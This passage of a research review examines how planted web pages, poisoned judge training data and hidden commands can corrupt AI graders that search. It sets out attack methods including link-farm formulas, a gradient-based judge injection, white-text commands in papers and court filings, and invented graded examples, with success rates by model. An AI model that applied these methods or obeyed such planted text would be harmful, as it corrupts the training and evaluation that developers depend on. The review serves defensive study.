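The outsider has no access to the rewards and the policy cannot write pages, but the policy can still learn to exploit a page the outsider wrote, without anyone arranging it. In the kettle example, someone publishes the false report that the agency cancelled the recall. At first, only one rollout in eight words its query in a way that retrieves the report. The grader accepts the report as support, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and similar queries become more common. After enough repetitions, the policy looks for news of a cancellation whenever someone asks about a recall. This happens without the outsider learning how the grader works or the policy learning who wrote the page.

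The closest experimental evidence concerns answers rather than grades. Yang and colleagues tested search agents on questions that require linking facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent could search up to four times, each time getting the top three passages from a collection of 21 million. For each question, a language model wrote a short false claim that gave a plausible wrong answer. The researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of the claim to the collection and left the passage with the true answer in place. They then counted how many of an agent's originally correct answers changed to the planted one.

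One copy overturned between 29% and 48% of the correct answers, depending on the agent, and eight copies overturned between 58% and 66%. Larger models were no more resistant within the range tested. With eight copies, the attack succeeded on 63% of questions for a model with 32 billion parameters and 61% for one with 7 billion. All of these are small open models by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest ones.

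Reinforcement learning appeared to make the problem slightly worse. Search-R1, trained from the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for matching the known answer, gave in on 66% of questions at eight copies. Yang and colleagues repeated that kind of training in two runs and got between 63% and 69%. The increase is small, since the agents had first answered only 17% to 26% of the 1,114 questions correctly, and five percentage points amount to roughly a dozen questions. But Search-R1 also did worse than its starting model with one copy and with three, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

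The training collection contained no planted copies. The policy learned to rely on the first passage that stated an answer because, in a clean collection, doing so is usually rewarded. An outsider can exploit that habit later without having influenced the training. Grading against a known answer does not prevent this, because the reward was correct throughout training.

The planted copies worked mainly by ending the search early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false. In a version trained by Yang and colleagues, the share of rollouts that reached the true passage fell from 72% with one copy to 31% with eight. With eight copies, rollouts ended with the false answer 34% of the time if they had reached the true passage and 82% of the time if they had not. This suggests that the verdict of a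 grader that searches may depend heavily on whether it keeps searching after the first plausible page.

Training can also help agents resist text planted by an outsider. Yang and colleagues trained agents on collections that included planted copies. They first showed the agents examples of searches that continued past the copies, then rewarded them for reaching the true passage. When there were eight copies, these agents gave in on only 29% to 31% of questions. Like an outcome gate, the method works only where developers already know the truth.

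In the full version of the mixed case, planted pages would be present during training, and a misled grader would reward the policy for citing them. The results from *EchoSpec* make this plausible but do not measure it, because the reward in that work came from known answers.

### How much access to the score matters

An attacker might control the questions a system trains on, some of the text behind its scores, or the scores themselves. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, EACL 2026) compares attacks on queries and on scores in a related setting, prompt optimization, where a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's standing instructions to raise its scores. The weights never change, but a false score can still push the system in the wrong direction.

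The researchers ran 50 rounds of rewriting with GPT-4.1, with harmful requests as the queries. They measured attack success as the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, and reported the highest share in any round minus the starting share. When the attacker controlled only the queries and an ordinary helpfulness model gave the scores, the result was −0.02. After the first batch of harmful requests, the optimizer had rewritten the instructions to emphasise safety. When the attacker replaced the helpfulness score with a measure of harmfulness, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.54, an increase of 0.48 before rounding. A different optimizer gave an increase of 0.45, and the newer GPT-5.1 gave 0.24.

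Other results from the same study make this comparison less clear. With two other scoring models, harmful queries alone raised attack success by 0.16 and 0.18. Appending false scores to the queries, without changing the real ones, raised it by 0.23 because the optimizer treated them as real feedback. Combining false scores with one of the weaker scoring models raised it by 0.48, as much as full control of the feedback did. Clearly marking where each query began and ended cut the effect of the false scores from 0.23 to 0.07. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between −0.02 and 0.48 is too large to dismiss.

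For graders that read web pages, the 0.48 is more a warning than an estimate, because the attacker in that experiment controlled every score, while a planted page influences only the grades for which the grader reads it. The false scores are a closer parallel, because they were also text in a place open to outsiders that a model mistook for something more authoritative.

*BadJudge* instead covers an attacker who corrupts the grader's training data. Tong and colleagues trained a judge to score answers from 1 to 5 and inserted a trigger, such as a rare word, into 10% of its training examples. They also trained the attacker's model to include the trigger in every answer. The judge was supposed to learn to give the top score to any answer containing the trigger, however poor the answer was.

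Researchers tested three levels of access. Someone who can only post on the web chooses the text of the poisoned examples, but not their scores or which ones the developers collect. A dishonest annotator also chooses the scores. Someone who distributes a ready-made judge controls everything. With the rare-word trigger, the attacker's answers got the top score 1.25% of the time at the first level, 25% at the second and 93.8% at the third. Before the poisoning, the attacker's answers never got the top score.

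The web-level attacker raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33, but the less conspicuous triggers, based on style or sentence structure, produced no gain at that level. Tong and colleagues also gave this attacker two advantages that few people who post on the web could count on. They put the trigger into examples that already had top scores, and they allowed poisoned examples to make up a tenth of the training data.

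Corrupting a grader's training from the web is hard, and it works only if the attacker's model also produces the trigger. Someone who plants a page for a finished grader to read needs neither access to the grader's training nor control of the policy, but the page affects only the questions that retrieve it, while a successful trigger works on any question. An attacker can also combine the two methods by corrupting the training of the search program. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training passages for a model that reorders search results, and it then ranked the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries. Corrupting that one component would put an attacker's pages in almost everything a grader retrieved.

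Developers can sometimes repair a corrupted judge without finding the trigger. When Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two poisoned judges that had been trained separately, the rate of top scores at the highest level of access fell from 93.8% to zero. Averaging weights would not help with a planted page, because a false report can also mislead a grader that was never poisoned.

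## How was web search manipulated?

Researchers have studied for more than twenty years how people manipulate search engines with misleading pages, and much of what they found applies to graders that search.

### Making a page look relevant

In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classified the methods then in use, with help from experts at a major search engine company. They defined spam as anything a person deliberately does to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value justifies. Relevance is how well a page matches a query, and importance is how prominent the page is on the web overall, regardless of the query. This definition covers much of what consultants sold as "ethical" optimization.

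Search engines judged relevance partly by counting words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a version in which a word's score on a page is its share of the page's text, multiplied by the number of documents in the collection and divided by the number that contain the word. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of 40 documents, it scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. A spammer has little influence over how many other documents contain the word, but he can double the score by making "apple" 12 of the 30 words, a practice called keyword stuffing.

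Some spammers pasted whole dictionaries into a page so that it would match rare queries, where it competed with few genuine pages. Others copied news articles and inserted their keywords, which got past filters that looked for plain repetition. Spammers also put keywords in titles, web addresses and the text of links. They abused the keyword list in a page's header so heavily that search engines gave it little weight or ignored it.

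A stuffed page looks absurd to a human reader, so spammers also needed ways to hide the stuffing. The simplest was hidden text, such as white words on a white background. Another was cloaking, or showing the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) a different page from the one readers see. The spammer's server recognises the crawler by its network address or by the name sent with its requests. A third method redirected the reader's browser to another page as soon as the stuffed one loaded. All three kept visitors and the search company's editors from noticing the methods that raised a page's rank, but did not raise it themselves.

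### Making a page look important

Links are harder to fake than words because many of them are on other people's pages. PageRank, the best-known measure of importance, relies on this. It treats a link as a recommendation that counts for more if the recommending page is itself important. One way to picture it is a reader who follows a random link with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it:

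p(i) = c × Σ p(j)/out(j) + (1 − c)/N

The sum covers every page j that links to page i, out(j) is the number of links on page j, and N is the number of pages on the web. The constant c is usually about 0.85. A page that nobody links to gets only the last term, 0.15/N.

A link farm is a group of pages built to raise the PageRank of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a farm can gain. Suppose k supporting pages each link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and there are no links from outside. Let p be the target's score and b the score of each supporting page. The target divides its score among k links, so

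b = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

p = ckb + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p = c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and, since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c),

p = (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N).

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target's score is about 46.5/N, roughly 310 times that of a page nobody links to. Without the links back, the target would score only 12.9/N, because the score that reached it would not circulate through the farm again. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

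A link from an outside page can raise the target's score far more than a farm page can. By the formula in *Link Spam Alliances*, a link from a page with a PageRank of 1,000/N and ten links in all adds as much to the score as about 667 more farm pages. Spammers therefore posted links in blog comments, wikis and unmoderated message boards, and they bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Some built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of software documentation, which attracted links from honest site owners and contained hidden links to spam.

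Spammers could also gain by cooperating. If two farms of 100 pages each link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 46.5/N to 86/N. The total PageRank of the two farms stays the same, but less of it goes to the supporting pages, which spammers don't need people to find.

### Why spam pays

The farm formula is linear in k, so the thousandth supporting page adds as much to the target's score as the first, about 0.46/N. PageRank itself therefore puts no limit on a farm's size. Spammers are limited by their time and the cost of domains and hosting, and these limits loosened. *Web Spam Taxonomy* describes large farms as prohibitively expensive a few years before 2005 and very common by then. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* adds that the web has no central authority to vouch for new pages. Some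 defences therefore relied on things that remained scarce, such as domain registrations and network addresses, but they did not fully solve the problem.

The organisers of AIRWeb (2005), the first workshop on adversarial information retrieval on the web, pointed out that people made hundreds of millions of searches each day, so spammers could gain a lot. Hand checks of pages collected in 2002 and 2003 found that 6.9% of one sample and 8.1% of another were spam. In a separate sample of sites from August 2003, drawn from every level of PageRank, 18% were spam. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. That group contained only 665 sites, so some spammers had reached the most prominent part of the web.

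### Authors who compete for rank

Spammers can exploit a ranking formula without knowing it, because they can see which pages rank highest. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 52 students who competed for course credit. In groups of five or six, the students wrote short texts for one of 31 search queries. Over eight rounds, a hidden formula ranked the texts, and the students could revise theirs after seeing the ranking and everyone's text.

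Losers copied earlier winners. Their texts moved steadily closer to the winners' texts on measures such as the share of the query's words that a text contained, whether they had started with higher or lower values. Winners tended not to change their texts.

The researchers also showed that copying makes sense for an author who knows little about how texts are scored. Suppose texts differ in only one respect, such as how often they use the query's words, and the score rises to a peak and then falls. A loser can't tell where the peak is, but since the winner scored higher, it must lie on the winner's side of his own text, and moving away from the winner cannot help. Revision also takes effort, so he minimises his possible regret by making the smallest change toward the winner that might win. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) notes that keyword stuffing can follow this pattern, because more repetition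 helps until checks on a page's quality begin to penalise it. The formula in the students' competition was more complicated, but the students behaved much as this model predicts.

Their behaviour was predictable. For rounds in which the lead changed hands, Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict the new winner from how each text had changed and how closely it resembled the previous winner. Without knowing the ranking formula, the program correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with the 75.3% that would have been correct if every text were labelled a loser.

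Search engines traditionally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that this rule can be sub-optimal once authors revise their pages to compete for higher rankings. Similarly, a grader that is accurate on today's web could become less accurate once people start writing pages to influence it.

Language models can now write the texts that compete for search rankings. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) had copies of a small model compete for 450 queries over 30 rounds each. They then trained the model to prefer writing texts like those ranked first over texts like those ranked last. The model received only the order of the texts, not their scores. In new competitions against several kinds of models without this training, the best trained version came first in 60% of rounds, compared with 11% for its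 best rival and 20% expected by chance.

Some of that skill carried over to ranking programs the model had not trained on. A version trained on one program won between 44% and 58% of rounds under three others, though a version trained on a different program won only 27% to 29%. In most rounds, the winning texts also stayed closer to the original document than the untrained models' texts did. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write text that a search program ranks highly, but not that a model would learn to do so when its reward comes from a grader at a later stage.

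*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that AI agents copy top-ranked documents as people do, which makes documents more alike. It also cites evidence that ranking programs built on language models favour text written by language models. If a grader's search tool has this bias, a false page written by a language model could outrank an accurate notice written by a person.

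### How search engines are doing now

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product searches, each for "best" plus a type of product, for about a year from August 2022. Affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader buys something, appeared on 29% of the pages in Google's results and 42% of those in Bing's, compared with 2.35% of pages in a large collection of web pages. The researchers collected Google's results through the search service Startpage.

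The gap overstates the effect of manipulation, because a search for the best headphones will return a higher share of shopping pages than the web as a whole contains. A fairer comparison is with a research search engine that ranked that same collection mainly by matching words, where 18% of results for the same queries had affiliate links. Although an affiliate link doesn't make a page spam, pages nearer the top of the results had more of these links on average and used more repetitive language.

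Google's ranking updates removed many spam sites, and Bing greatly reduced the number of pages crowded with affiliate links. The improvements from Google's updates were mostly short-lived, and affiliate pages slowly regained ground between them. Some sites began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced spam, so a site's good record did not guarantee that its later pages would be genuine. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines were in a continuing struggle with spam, although Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the study. A developer who saves search results for a grader might therefore get noticeably better or worse pages depending on the week.

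### Pages written for AI answers

AI assistants that search the web have created a new market for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or changing pages so that these assistants use them in their answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that much of the evidence covers only part of the process.

The best-known claim is that generative engine optimization (GEO) can increase a page's visibility by up to 40%. In the experiment behind it, researchers took the top five Google results for a question, rewrote one, and gave all five to a language model. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The model was always given the rewritten page, so the experiment did not test whether a search would have found it. A later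 test, SAGEO Arena, included a search over 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and reduced its citations by about 6%.

A page that persuades the model may therefore be harder to find through search. This protects a grader that runs its own searches, but not one that opens any address the answer cites, because the policy can give it the page's address directly.

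According to *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), which cites earlier work, search engines that use language models filter out classic spam tricks at the retrieval stage, but text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found that text closely matching the user's query influences these models most, even when the text is false. If a user asks for the best and cheapest smartphones, the model is likely to recommend a site that claims to sell them. Martinez reports that one of the 2024 paper's attacks raised the rate at which a system recommended a nonexistent camera from 34.0% to 59.4%.

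Matching a page to likely queries is ordinary good practice in search, which makes spam harder to define. Rather than judging a page by this technique alone, Martinez proposes checking whether the changes keep the facts true, whether the evidence is real, whether the page contains hidden commands, and whether its commercial purpose is disclosed.

GEO gets weaker as more people use it. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested legitimate ways of improving pages, including cases where several competitors used them at once. By Martinez's account, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain, and the gains shrank as more sites joined in. This is less reassuring for graders than for shoppers, because dozens of companies compete to be named the best headphones, but someone who plants a false page on an obscure fact may have no competition. For example, probably nobody is optimizing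 the safety agency's notice about a recalled kettle.

The clearest evidence of GEO at scale comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO company to publish two articles about a company they had invented. They noted which other clients the accounts that published the articles were promoting, then searched for those clients' names on three content platforms to find more accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, though on the video platform Bilibili they had a median of nine followers. Nearly all promotion of lesser-known brands was for ordinary goods and services. A growing share of the articles were ranked lists that answered a buyer's question and placed the client at the top.

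Tang and colleagues put such questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from the network's known accounts. The share rises to 20% if every page that names the client is also counted, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions put to eight of the assistants, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68%. These figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions, and they apply only to topics the network had targeted. The evidence is more direct for Baidu's assistant, which ranked road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", a phrase from the network's campaign. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles.

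### From rankings to grades

Most of these techniques have a counterpart against a grader that reads outside text. Experiments on rankings or AI answers support some of the counterparts below, and others follow only from how graders work.

| Technique in web search | Counterpart against a grader | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | A false page worded like the question or the claim under review | Close matches to a query sway AI answers, but plain repetition does not help |
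| Weaving keywords into copied articles | One false statement in an otherwise accurate copy | Inferred |
| Hidden text | Instructions or claims that the grader reads and people do not see | The method is the same, but the target is a model's verdict instead of a word count |
| Cloaking | A server that gives the grader's crawler its own version of a page | Inferred; it requires a crawler that the server can recognise |
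| Link farm | Copies of one false claim on sites that seem independent | Yang and colleagues found that more copies overturned more of a search agent's correct answers |
| Comments on trusted sites, expired domains | A false claim on a wiki, forum or old domain that the grader trusts | Inferred |
| Copying the winner | Training that strengthens whatever scored well | Mordo and colleagues showed this for rankings |
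| Ranked lists for AI assistants | The same lists, read by a grader that uses similar search tools | Tang and colleagues showed that assistants cite them |

Of these techniques, the link farm needs the most adjustment to apply to a grader. A link farm uses many pages to raise the ranking of one, and readers never need to see the supporting pages. A grader that reads eight passages doesn't count links, but it may treat agreement between passages as confirmation. Copies of the attacker's claim therefore have to appear in the search results. A handful could fill everything the grader reads, so an attack might need far fewer pages than a link farm did.

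Spammers also have less financial incentive to attack graders. A high ranking brings a spammer visitors every day, while he usually earns nothing from a wrong grade in someone else's training run. This makes deliberate attacks on graders less likely than the history of web spam might suggest. But pages written to influence AI assistants are profitable, and they can reach a grader by accident, as ordinary spam can.

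People also see what a search engine returns. Readers complain about bad results, journalists write about them, and researchers like Bevendorff and colleagues can collect and measure them from outside. Often nobody sees what a grader reads. During training it may read tens of thousands of sets of pages, while the developers see an average score. They could save those pages and read a sample, but nobody will complain if they don't. An attacker's page also doesn't have to look convincing to a person if it is meant only for a grader.

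Finally, a spammer gets far less feedback than a policy in training, which can receive tens of thousands of grades in one run. Raifer's students saw eight rankings for each query, and Mordo and colleagues trained their model on 13,500 rankings. A spammer on the real web must wait for a crawler to return before learning whether a change worked.

An outside attacker can sometimes practice against a grader as much as the policy can. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warns that when a search company uses a language model to label pages as relevant, a site owner could run the same model or a similar one and adjust pages until they score well. Spammers could never run their own copy of Google to test pages this way. But if a developer uses an open-weight model as a grader and publishes its instructions, an attacker can download the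 model and test a false page against it as often as they like before putting the page online. The attacker would still have to get the real grader to retrieve the page.

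## Can hidden instructions change a grader's verdict?

Hidden instructions can change a grader's verdict, but the effect depends heavily on the model. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, text addressed to the grader often changed the verdict. The largest models tested in 2026 mostly ignore a plain command, but many small ones still follow it. Small models are also the cheapest to run over tens of thousands of rollouts. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the text in the item under review rather than in a page the grader looked up.

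### Early attacks

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced an attack called JudgeDeceiver. The grader reads a question and several answers, then picks the best one. The attacker controls one answer and knows the grader's published instructions, but he can't see the competing answers, so he has a public language model write stand-ins for them. He then searches for a string of tokens, δ, to add to his own answer. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses, the main one being

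L(δ) = −log P(v | x, δ).

Here x is the grader's prompt, including all the answers, and v is the verdict the attacker wants, such as a sentence saying answer B is better. The second loss gives extra weight to the token that names the winner. The third keeps the string close to ordinary text, which makes it harder for filters to spot. The search uses gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of the grader or of a similar model.

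Shi and colleagues first tested this attack on two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Al Masoud and colleagues give its success rate as 89% to 99%.

An attack can also succeed without access to the grader's weights. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compared four attacks on five graders, using 50 items from each of four tasks that ranged from rating chat answers to reviewing code. An attack counted as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed which answer won. The strongest attack repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on the grader's responses. It succeeded in 73.8% of attempts against the small open model Gemma-3-4B, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus. A single command with no rewriting succeeded in 66.7%, 32.4% and 29.8% of attempts against the same three models, respectively.

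Maloyan and Namiot also compared placing text in the submitted work with placing it in the grader's own instructions. The strongest method succeeded in 53.2% of attempts when the text was in the submitted work and 68.5% when it was in the instructions. Outsiders can rarely edit a grader's instructions, but a model that writes criteria from search results, like the one in DR Tulu, could copy a planted line into a criterion. The line would then be part of the grader's instructions, where the attack worked more often.

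Such a line doesn't have to look like an attack. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which small edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while it still did well on the usual benchmarks. Models trained on the judge's preferences then picked up the bias.

Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are far from robust. However, the newest graders in their table of attacks date from the first half of 2025, and later tests have had more mixed results.

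### Essays and research papers

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton School ran the largest of the later tests, with about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. They compared scores for the clean paper with scores for versions containing a command to award full marks. The command was one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each grading model scored each version ten times, from 0 to 10 on a five-part rubric.

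The commands raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by nearly 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

The average for the three large models hides differences between them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed their scores in any condition. Gemini 3 Pro raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points when the long command was at the beginning or middle of a research paper, but not when it was at the end. GPT-4o mini was most affected by text at the end. An attacker who doesn't know which model will grade the text therefore can't tell which position will work best. The attacker has even less control on a web page, because a search tool may pass on only part of it.

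The large models mentioned the planted command in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1%. A developer who looks for attacks by reading the grader's explanations would miss almost all of them, including those that failed.

Wanjura and colleagues used simple commands and warned that more sophisticated ones might work better. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues had already tried 15 strategies on 13 models acting as peer reviewers in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025). Some strategies disguised the command as a formatting task or a puzzle, some garbled its spelling, and others invented endorsements. The researchers hid the text in tiny white type in the corner of a paper's last page, but software that converts the file to text still picks it up.

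The 200 test documents included accepted and rejected conference submissions and 30 blank templates with no scientific content. Each model scored the documents on seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total of 21 or more counted as acceptance. The most effective strategy raised Mistral-Small's acceptance rate by 86 percentage points. The largest increase for Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, was 82 points. Qwen3, a model of about the same size, was unaffected or nearly unaffected by most strategies, though one raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 points.

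Sahoo and colleagues tested the five proprietary models on 50 documents. No strategy made GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini accept more papers. The largest increase in acceptance rate was 2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, so 13 points is only about six papers.

GPT-5 mini's scores rose by up to 1.84 points out of 35, but no rejection became an acceptance. The increase would matter in reinforcement learning, where the score itself is the reward, even though it hardly matters to a conference that only needs a decision.

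### Real papers and court filings

Sahoo and colleagues report that authors have tried this outside experiments, by hiding commands to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. These authors had reason to expect AI reviewers, since one estimate attributes up to 21% of the reviews at a leading machine-learning conference to AI. The cases don't establish that any paper was accepted as a result.

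Masnick and Moody, in *Prompt injection stories*, describe a similar attempt in Connecticut's Superior Court. In July 2026 a plaintiff representing himself filed a motion containing tiny white text on a white background. The text instructed any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and work toward reversing a clerk's decision against him. The judge found the text and ordered him to explain why the court shouldn't punish him. His reply contained more hidden text. At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, because some orders contained only the word "denied" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings.

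Earlier in 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for hiding instructions in a filing. In both cases the court could examine the whole document and knew who had submitted it. A developer who finds a command on a web page may not know who wrote it or which grader it was meant for.

### Marking against a rubric

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested graders that mark exam answers against a rubric. Many training rewards work in a similar way. The test used 30 questions in four subject areas, with 100 real student answers per question. The attacker had to use the same text on every question and could not see the questions or the rubrics.

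The researchers compared three kinds of text. The first was a set of handwritten commands. The second was a command that another language model wrote and refined using only the scores it received. The third was a set of 32 invented examples of graded answers, each given full marks regardless of quality.

On average, 56.9% of attacks raised the score. This measure counts any increase, so it isn't directly comparable to the Wharton figures. Handwritten commands raised the scores Gemini 3 Flash gave on 84% to 91% of answers, depending on the subject, and succeeded every time against Llama-3.1-8B. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, both kinds of command succeeded less than 10% of the time.

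The invented examples worked much better against Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising scores on 53% of answers in one subject area and 72% in another. Li and colleagues chose this method because developers often give graders real marked examples to show how strict to be. The invented examples imitate that guidance without telling the grader to ignore its instructions. This also makes them harder to filter. A detector that caught 94% of the handwritten commands caught 78% of the invented examples.

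A long web page has room for a list of marked answers, so an attacker could try the same thing on a grader that searches the web. The experiment doesn't show whether the grader would treat examples on a web page as guidance.

### Commands inside a search passage

The closest test to a grader reading a retrieved page uses relevance judges, models that decide whether a passage answers a search query. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, added text to passages from a standard search collection and compared two open models' labels with human ones. They counted a false positive when a model rated a passage more relevant than people had.

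GPT-OSS-20B had a false-positive rate of 22% on the original passages. An English command raised it to 69%, and a Russian one raised it to 38%. With a Swahili command the rate was 18%, slightly lower than with no command. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 26% to 54% with the English command and to 62% with the Russian one. A filter that looks only for suspicious English phrases would therefore miss some effective attacks.

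The researchers also inserted the query itself into passages, much as web spammers stuffed pages with keywords. This raised the false-positive rate to at most 31% for GPT-OSS-20B and 38% for Qwen3-32B. It was less effective than an English command, but a filter that removed most commands often failed to classify the copied query as an attack and left it in place.

A stronger model isn't always a safer grader. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that GPT-4o was often more vulnerable than the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B when researchers inserted sentences into passages.

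### The newest graders

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested more recent models. Each judge compared a correct answer with an incorrect one. Subramanian then added a note to the incorrect answer, telling the judge that someone had verified it and that it deserved to win. The test used 300 pairs from two benchmarks. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that the note reversed. Decision models are cheap systems that return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text.

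| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |
| DReX-Max, a decision model | 0% |
| Jev 1.14, a decision model | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide, a decision model | 49.0% |

The note even made some judges more accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. Every judge was told to ignore claims in the answers about grading, so these results may not apply to a grader without that warning.

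Plain commands have a similar effect on safety filters. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that direct commands and self-justifying text got past at most 6% of each tested system's blocks on harmful requests, including GPT-6 Astra's.

Recent Claude and GPT models therefore resist simple commands well, apart from some of the smaller ones. The Gemini models tested have been less consistent, and small open models often fail. But a model's name isn't enough to predict the result. GPT-5 mini accepted no extra papers in the peer-review test, yet handwritten commands raised its marks on 64% to 99% of exam answers. The two tests used different texts, prompts and measures of success. In a benchmark reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues, changing only the prompt template altered the grader's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Developers need to test the model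 together with the prompt they will use.

### From the answer to the retrieved page

A planted web page differs from a planted answer in ways these experiments don't measure. The page has to appear in the search results, and the grader reads it alongside other pages. The grader also uses the page as evidence about an answer, not as the answer to be graded. A model might obey commands in evidence more often or less often than commands in an answer.

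Whoever wrote the page also doesn't know which answers the grader will check. In the kettle example, suppose the grader reads the same page for all four rollouts, and the page contains a command to pass every answer. If the grader follows it, all four rewards become 1 and every advantage becomes 0. The policy doesn't learn the false claim, but it also doesn't learn what the correct grades would have taught it.

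The command would teach the falsehood only if it made the grader pass answers that report a cancelled recall and fail the others. A general command can still influence training if some rollouts retrieve the page and others don't, because the policy then learns to repeat the search that found it. On a benchmark, which involves no training, a general command would only inflate the score.

### Persuasion without a command

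A grader that ignores every planted instruction can still score a wrong answer too high, as the persuasion experiment in *Can You Trick the Grader?* showed. GPT-4o wrote the wrong math solutions, and the judges scored each one from 0 to 5 with and without added persuasion.

The largest average increase on any benchmark was 8%, when the score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to wrong solutions to competition problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant judge, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. The strongest technique was to suggest that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Mentioning the effort behind a solution raised scores in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, while appeals to pity did so in only seven. Warning the judges about persuasion reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

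These increases are small, and the judges are old models. But group-relative training can turn a small undeserved gain into a large advantage, so it could strengthen a behavior that barely changes the average score.

Newer judges are also sensitive to wording and apparent authority. In Subramanian's tests, adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed between 58% and 91% of verdicts by the judges that write text. Two models checked the rewrites and found that most kept the original substance, apart from one set that added quotations. A filter for planted instructions would not remove fake citations or emotional wording.

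## Can false evidence fool a grader that searches?

A false page may still mislead a grader that ignores every planted command. The closest tests are on automated fact-checkers, which take a claim, search for evidence and return a verdict. A developer could turn one into a grader by giving it the policy's answer as the claim and converting the verdict into a number. In the most detailed test, false evidence reversed more than 40% of the verdicts that a fact-checker had got right, while planted commands reversed fewer than 20%. Those fact-checkers ran on a small model from 2024, and newer models range from very resistant to fairly easy to fool.

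### An attack on two fact-checkers

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has its own collection of documents from Google Search, averaging about 823 items in this experiment. The fact-checker searches that saved collection, much as the verifier in *Train for Truth* searches pages saved before training.

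Both main targets break a claim into parts. InFact, which won the AVeriTeC competition in 2024, writes a list of sub-questions, searches for evidence on each one and combines the answers. DEFAME plans as it goes, choosing new searches based on what it has found. The researchers also built a simple system that uses the claim itself as its search query. Each search returned the five closest items, and all three systems ran on GPT-4o mini.

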